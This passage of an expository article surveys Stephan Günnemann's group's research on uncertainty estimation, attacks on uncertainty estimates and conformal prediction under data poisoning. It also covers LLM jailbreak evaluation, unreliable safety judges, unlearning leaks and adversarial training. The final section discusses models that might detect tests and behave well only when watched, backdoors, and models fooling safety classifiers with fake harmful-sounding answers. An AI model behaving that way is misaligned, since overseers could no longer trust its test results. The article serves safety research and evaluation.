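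Without any added noise, the Cora-ML papers with the least evidence of their own included one whose "abstract" was just "Internal Report 97-01".

Stadler and colleagues changed edges only at random, which is a mild test compared with the attacks Günnemann has studied. If confident neighbours make a model more certain about a node, a fraudster could presumably make a fake account seem more credible by linking it to well-established ones. The results do not show whether this would work.

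The axioms also assume homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to be alike. In a graph of words linked by grammar, adjectives attach to nouns, and a confident prediction about a noun is no reason to be confident about the adjective. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, studied how much information each layer of a GNN holds about a node's class. In a neural network that uses no edges, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the class can be lost but never gained. Each layer of a GNN also brings in nodes one step further away. They proved that the information after a layer equals the information before it, minus what the layer loses (or plus what it recovers from neighbours), plus what the more distant nodes add. If linked nodes are alike, the more distant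 nodes add little, and one layer is enough to estimate the density. If linked nodes differ, each layer may hold information the others lack.

Their method therefore joins a node's vectors from all layers into one long vector and measures the distance to its nearest neighbours in that space. A large distance means high epistemic uncertainty. The method needs no retraining and does not assume that linked nodes are alike. On Roman Empire, a graph whose linked nodes mostly differ, it scored 76.9 for left-out classes, against 64.0 for the Graph Posterior Network. Some of this gap may come from the underlying classifiers, since the Graph Posterior Network classified only 49% of the known nodes correctly, while the network used with the new method classified 88% correctly. An ensemble of ten such networks came close with 76.2. The advantage was clearer for nodes with mildly corrupted features, where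 the new method reached 93.8 and the best alternative 87.9. On Amazon Ratings, another graph of this kind, the new method led with 61.2 for left-out classes, which is not far above chance.

### Sequences

Günnemann's group had used Dirichlet counts for sequences a year before the Posterior Network. In *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction* (2019), Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann set out to predict the next event in a series with irregular gaps. The most likely next event can change as time passes without one. For example, when a car approaches another from behind, one first expects it to overtake, a little later to brake, and eventually to crash. For gaps much longer than any in the data, a model's prediction should be highly uncertain.

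In one of their two models, a recurrent neural network processes the past events and then places a few bell-shaped curves along the time axis for each class. The logarithm of α_c at time τ is the weighted sum of these curves. The sum is zero far from all of them, so α_c returns to 1 and the evidence disappears. The network could still place a high curve where it had no data, so Biloš and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the prediction back towards the prior. The Posterior Network later limited such unfounded confidence through its design, which fixes the total density.

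This model predicted the class of the next event correctly 91% of the time on signals from a car's indicators, compared with 86% and 83% for two established neural models. The gain was much smaller on rewards from a question-and-answer website (52% against 51%). To test the model's uncertainty estimates, Biloš and colleagues shifted the times of 10% of the events and tried to detect the shifted ones. Detection worked better with the Dirichlet counts than with the predicted class probabilities.

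*UnHiPPO* (Lienen, Saydemir and Günnemann, 2025) deals with uncertainty in the measurements given to state space models, which compress a sequence of any length into a state of fixed size. Many of these models begin training with HiPPO, a scheme in which the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial curve fitted to the signal so far. HiPPO treats each new measurement as exact, so the curve also follows the noise.

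Lienen and colleagues instead treat the measurements as noisy readings of a hidden signal and apply the Kalman filter, a standard method for such problems. At each step the filter extends the curve, compares the extension with the new measurement and corrects the curve only part of the way. High-degree polynomials shoot off towards infinity outside the range of the data, so the researchers had to change the equations to make the curve continue roughly in a straight line. The whole step still reduces to

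m_k = A_k m_{k−1} + B_k y_k,

where m_k is the estimated state, y_k is the measurement, and the matrix A_k and vector B_k can be computed in advance. This has the same form as HiPPO's update, so the finished model runs no slower.

The new scheme improved accuracy on recordings of spoken words when the data were noisy and slightly reduced it when they were almost clean. Unlike the other methods here, it gives the user no estimate of uncertainty. The filter calculates a variance, but that variance does not depend on the measurements, and the model receives only the estimated state.

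### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker could also mislead a model's user by changing the uncertainty estimate and leaving the prediction alone. An obvious way to do this in the Posterior Network is through its encoder, which is an ordinary neural network. A small change to the input might move z into a region of high density.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), the group tested Dirichlet-based models, the family that includes the Posterior Network. The researchers designed attacks that make a model confident about unfamiliar data or uncertain about familiar data. When models with standard training were attacked, their uncertainty estimates no longer reliably indicated which predictions were correct, and high uncertainty did not reliably reveal inputs altered to fool the classifier. The group also tried adversarial training and gave the first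 certificates for such models.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability such as 90%. It does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The method needs a trained classifier and labelled calibration data not used in training. It records the score the classifier gives to the true class of each calibration example, then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold.

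The guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, as long as the calibration and test data come from the same source. A bad classifier produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, and for some kinds of input the sets may miss the true label far more often.

An attacker who poisons the calibration data can shift the threshold, and one who poisons the training data can change the scores. Scholten and Günnemann (*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, 2024) defend against both by splitting the data and voting, as some poisoning certificates for ordinary predictions do. They train a classifier on each part of the training data and base each class's score on its share of the votes. They also split the calibration data, build one prediction set from each part, and keep only the classes that appear in enough of these sets.

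With 22 parts and a target of 90%, a class must appear in at least 18 sets. This threshold follows from the binomial distribution and preserves the 90% guarantee on clean data. One poisoned calibration example can affect only one set, so a class that appears in all 22 stays in the final set after four poisoned examples. A class that appears in none cannot enter the final set after 15.

The results on CIFAR-10 match this calculation. With four of the 1,000 calibration images poisoned, more than 93% of the final sets provably could not lose a class. With 15 poisoned, more than 87% provably could not gain one. The sets included the true class 90.2% of the time. They contained 0.94 classes on average, so at least 6% of them were empty.

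Poisoned training data are much harder to handle. Scholten and Günnemann split the training images among 100 classifiers, so each had little to learn from, and the average set grew to 3.18 of the ten classes. With four poisoned training images, they could guarantee for only 34% of the sets that no class would be lost. With three poisoned images in each of the two datasets, the figure was 31%. Like other certificates, this guarantee also applies to wrong predictions, in this case sets that lack the true class.

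### Language models

A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary in meaning. This works reasonably well if there is one right answer. But the question "Which ocean borders the USA?" has two, the Pacific and the Atlantic, and a model that alternates between them looks uncertain although it is never wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), by Tomov, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, argues that uncertainty estimates for language models fail under this kind of ambiguity.

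*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a paper from outside the group, found that uncertainty scores for Gemma 3 12B could be too high or too low. When a question had several right answers, correct responses received higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped with those of wrong responses. When a question was unclear, the scores were too low because the model often stuck to one interpretation. For some models, asking directly about their confidence detected unclear questions better.

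Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each response into a form that suits the task before comparing responses. For questions with several answers, this form is a set. The distance between two sets is the number of items that appear in only one of them. The method then builds the set with the smallest average distance to all the sampled sets, by including every item that appears in at least half of them. That smallest average distance, the Bayes risk, is the measure of uncertainty:

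R = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of responses that contain item i.

If every response names both the Pacific and the Atlantic, the risk is 0. If a third of the responses name only the Pacific, a third only the Atlantic and a third only the Indian Ocean, no ocean appears in half of them. The combined answer is then the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer, and the risk is 1. The risk is also 1 if half the responses name only the Pacific and half only the Atlantic, even though the combined answer then correctly contains both oceans. The model still looks uncertain in this case, so sets solve the problem only if each response lists every answer the model treats as correct.

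For such cases, Tomov and colleagues also suggest asking the model for a probability for each answer. The risk then measures how much these stated distributions differ between responses. If every response gives 50% to each ocean, the risk is zero, because all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the responses give very different probabilities that average 50:50, the risk is high. This restores the distinction between (50, 50) and (1, 1), provided that the stated probabilities are meaningful.

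They tested four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and drew 20 responses per question. On four of five tasks, the Bayes risk predicted answer quality better than the existing measures. On the fifth, trivia with a single right answer, it was only competitive with those measures, which were designed for that case. Combining the responses often gave better answers too. On questions with several answers, the smaller Gemma model had an average of 0.73 missing or wrong items, down from 0.89 with a standard method. The gains were largest when the responses disagreed.

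If the task has one correct result, whether a set or a distribution, the Bayes risk cannot exceed the average distance between the model's responses and that result. A high risk therefore proves that the responses are far from the truth on average. The responses can also be far from the truth when the risk is low, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has a risk of zero.

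## Language models and the relation to AI safety

A language model can also fail by giving a correct answer that it should have refused, such as working instructions for a crime. Günnemann's group began working on this problem around the time Leo Schwinn joined it as a postdoctoral researcher in late 2023. The group also develops its own attacks on language models to measure how well their safety training withstands them.

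"Robustness" means something different for language models than for GNNs. A language model is robust if it follows its developer's safety rules even when a hostile user writes the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to break those rules.

This makes robustness much harder to measure, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The attacker may write anything, so there is no perturbation set, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated attacks do worse than skilled humans and often fail even against undefended models, so they make models look safer than they are and give only a loose upper bound on robustness. Lower bounds from certificates are mostly missing, because certificates were already hard to scale to large image datasets and language models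 are far bigger than image classifiers.

A simple way to check robustness tests for images does not work for language models. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a different one, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is faulty. Unlimited attacks on language models often fail unless someone puts in a lot of manual work, so a failed attack does not show whether the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying narrower questions, such as one type of harm at a time, on open models that other researchers can also use.

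### Noise in safety tests

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, including Günnemann, 2026) divides a typical safety test into three stages. Researchers choose a dataset of harmful requests, run an attack algorithm to make the model comply, and then decide whether its responses are harmful. The result is an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack worked, and each stage adds noise or bias to it.

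The datasets are small, usually 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so many published differences between methods could be chance. Beyer and colleagues looked at a 2024 comparison of two commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated from a chart that o1 had answered about 232 questions from a public set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Claude about 222, a difference that is not statistically significant. The study's conclusion still held, but only because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets.

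At the second stage, small software details matter a lot. GCG, a standard automated attack, succeeded on 91% of requests against Llama 2 when the software handled one invisible whitespace token correctly, and on 63% when it did not. On Llama 3.1, five reasonable setups of the same attack gave success rates between 71% and 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, reduced the rate to 47%. These tests used only 100 requests each, so some of the spread between the five setups may be noise, but the gap between 91% and 63% is hard to explain as noise.

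Attacks also differ in how much computation they use, and researchers often compare them without correcting for this. Training a defence on the same target phrases that the test attack aims for also biases the results, because the defence looks strong but may fail against an attack with a different aim. Günnemann's group had found a similar problem with graph defences in 2022.

The third stage usually relies on an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.27 million responses. The judges' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% between models, even though those models were all versions of Mistral 7B. The ranking of two defences can therefore depend on the choice of judge.

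Most of the remedies are straightforward. Researchers should use larger datasets and report confidence intervals, or at least agree on one small subset for quick experiments and keep the full set for main claims. They should compare attacks using the same amount of compute, use more than one judge, and check about 100 verdicts by hand for every new attack or defence. They should also report how often a defended model refuses harmless questions, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

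Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per request, so larger datasets would exclude poorer laboratories. Large effects are visible even in small samples, and image generation advanced quickly although its standard metrics were poor. These are fair points about finding promising ideas, but they help less with measuring how often a model fails, which is what its users want to know.

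### Checking the judges

LLM judges had seemed reliable because they agreed well with people on standard test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with Schwinn as corresponding author, compared the judges with human ratings on the outputs of actual attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful.

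The researchers then tested four judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. On average the judges did only slightly better. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

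The comparison with a coin toss applies only to responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People rated only these, since most of the rest were plain refusals. The four judges were therefore tested mainly on difficult cases and would do much better on an ordinary mix of responses. But the flagged responses are the ones counted in a published success rate, and people rated well over a thousand of them harmless.

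Errors by the judge matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A single attempt has a 0.1% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000, even if the model never writes anything harmful. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

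The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated as harmful. It accounts only for false positives. Nobody rated the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the study can't estimate how many real successes the judges miss. For future tests, the study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, which is still low for a measuring instrument. This restriction also leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

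### What repeated sampling reveals

Many safety tests evaluate only one response per prompt, generated by choosing the most likely next word at every step. In ordinary use, models choose words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows that testing a single response can miss problems that appear in the others.

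One example Scholten and colleagues use is unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Other researchers had made a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, and this seemed to have worked, judging by the model's most likely answers. When Scholten and colleagues sampled repeatedly, the correct answers came back. For 38% of the questions, they could not rule out a leak probability above 10%. They found the same pattern with harmful requests. Three small models looked fairly safe judged by their most likely answers, but the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers was higher.

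They therefore propose an upper bound on the probability p that the next answer is bad. It uses the same kind of statistics with which randomized smoothing bounds a share of votes. The simplest case is a test with no bad answers at all. If each answer is bad with probability p, the chance of seeing n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

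(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%, so a model that gives a thousand clean answers could still give about 3,000 bad ones in a million queries. A tester would need about three million clean answers to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The bound holds for language models of any size because it makes no assumption about how the model works. Unlike a certificate, however, it covers only one fixed prompt, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes a word. It also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses bad answers, both the count of zero and the bound are wrong.

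Scholten and colleagues also trained models to vary their responses less on questions whose answers they were supposed to forget, while keeping responses to other questions varied. This reduced the leaks found by sampling.

### A defence against ordinary rephrasing

Safety training often fails against simple changes in wording. A model may refuse an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to the training data. Adversarial training teaches a language model to refuse a fixed list of harmful prompts, even after worst-case small changes to the numbers that represent their words. This protects against inputs close to the listed prompts but leaves most of natural language uncovered.

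Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), extends the list with prompts generated by a second language model, of a type that learns prompts and responses together. This model starts from a harmful response and generates varied prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The researchers keep the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and apply the usual adversarial training to them. The training also penalises drifting from the original model on harmless conversations.

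They tested the result with five attacks on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. The table compares DAT with continuous adversarial training (CAT), an earlier method that Günnemann and Schwinn helped develop, and with MixAT, which combines two kinds of attack during training. The columns for harmless questions give the score on XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous.

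| | Llama 3 8B: requests broken | Llama 3 8B: harmless questions | Qwen 2.5 14B: requests broken | Qwen 2.5 14B: harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 66% | 100% | 75% |
| CAT | 88% | 46% | 93% | 54% |
| MixAT | 77% | 46% | 75% | 39% |
| DAT | 36% | 46% | 18% | 46% |

These gaps are much too large to be chance, even with 100 requests. General knowledge barely declined on Llama and fell slightly on Qwen. On harmless questions, however, DAT did about as badly as the older methods on Llama.

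However, nearly all of the improvement comes from one of the five attacks, which generates its prompts by the same technique that DAT uses to make its training data. That attack succeeded on 88% of requests against the Llama model trained with CAT and 32% against the one trained with DAT. CAT did about as well as DAT against the other four attacks. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on different collections of requests, and the generated prompts transfer well between models, so the gain is probably more than memorisation. Still, training on the kind of prompt an attack uses gives a defence an advantage against that attack, and none of the five attacks was designed to break DAT.

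The judge was StrongREJECT, and people had often found that responses it flagged were harmless. For every method, the true success rate may therefore be lower than the one in the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not include adversarially trained models, so it is unclear whether the judge's errors favour one such model over another.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the method would work if the generated prompts were realistic enough. If their distribution differs from that of real prompts by at most ε on average, and no loss exceeds M, the risk on real prompts differs from the risk in training by at most 2Mε. Nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts, so nobody can measure ε directly. The experimental results are still encouraging, since the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 54% to 22% with 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one.

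### Günnemann's public statements

In an interview with TUM in February 2024, Günnemann doubted that every decision by an AI system needs an explanation. People often can't explain their own decisions either, he said, and sometimes lack the expertise to follow what an algorithm does. If an algorithm designs a drug with the right properties, it may not matter how the algorithm found it. He made an exception for clinical practice, where a doctor needs to know how the system reached a diagnosis.

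He also contrasted language models like ChatGPT with autonomous driving and medicine, where it matters that decisions are "truly correct". He said such systems would need much more development before anyone could use them in practice. The contrast was plausible when people used ChatGPT mainly to draft text. It is weaker now that language models act as agents, and his own group treats their errors as serious in its safety studies.

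In the same interview, he said it was "too soon to speak of true intelligence" because generative models did not yet fully cover deductive reasoning and planning. He left open whether existing methods could ever achieve this. Language models have since proved open mathematical conjectures and carried out long software projects, so the examples of deductive reasoning and planning no longer support his point. Whether this amounts to true intelligence depends on the definition, and he had begun the interview by saying that intelligence is hard to define.

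By August 2025, Günnemann had discussed AI agents in an interview with the Bavarian broadcaster BR. He said that an agent, unlike an assistant, plans and carries out the steps towards a goal on its own. Asked whether agents would replace people in fields such as law or management, he expected humans to keep the final decision: "it will not be the agent who makes the decision", according to the Munich Data Science Institute's *Stephan Günnemann in a BR interview on AI agents*. This forecast about how people will use agents does not explain how a person could check the work of an agent that is faster or more expert than they are.

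Several of his group's certificates deal with data poisoning, which came up in an August 2026 article in the German technology magazine t3n. Günnemann pointed out that people might manipulate training data for political influence or economic advantage, according to *Stephan Günnemann Featured in t3n on Data Poisoning and AI Security* (2026), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning. No public statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation has turned up.

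Günnemann is a founding director of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI), a graduate school that TUM and LMU Munich set up in 2022. It trains master's and doctoral students in safety, security, privacy and responsibility.

### Models with goals of their own

Much AI safety research deals with a different danger, that training might give a model goals its developers did not intend and that the model might hide them. Schwinn and colleagues define their subject as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone alters the input. In this definition, the model already has the right objective, and the adversary is a person outside it. Making a model's behaviour more stable does not help if its objective is wrong.

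Researchers in both fields still share some concerns, including misuse and worst-case rather than average behavior. Tests for deception also need enough samples and a judge that works. Backdoors matter to both fields, since a deceptive model, like a backdoored one, might behave well until it has an opportunity. But the group's certificates against backdoors assume that somebody tampered with a limited amount of the data or changed it only slightly. They do not cover a bad goal that emerges from ordinary training on clean data.

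Deception would also undermine the measurements. The 0.3% bound assumes that the thousand test answers come from the same distribution as answers in later use. A model that can detect a test could give a thousand good answers and behave differently afterwards, and the calculation would not reveal it. Uncertainty estimates based on how much answers vary would also miss a false answer that a deceptive model gives consistently.

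A version of this problem already affects judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work in which models gave deliberately false answers that sounded harmful but were not, and safety classifiers wrongly counted them as successful attacks.

Among the objections to their own paper, Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that current models may adjust their outputs deceptively when a fictitious description of their situation gives them a reason to. They suggest that researchers should perhaps rely less on inputs and outputs and study what happens inside the model. This suggestion is in some tension with Günnemann's remark about the drug. In that case an explanation is unnecessary because chemists can test the drug without trusting the algorithm that designed it. Tests provide no such independent check on a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it, so understanding its inner workings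 could be useful even to people who don't care how it reaches its ordinary answers.
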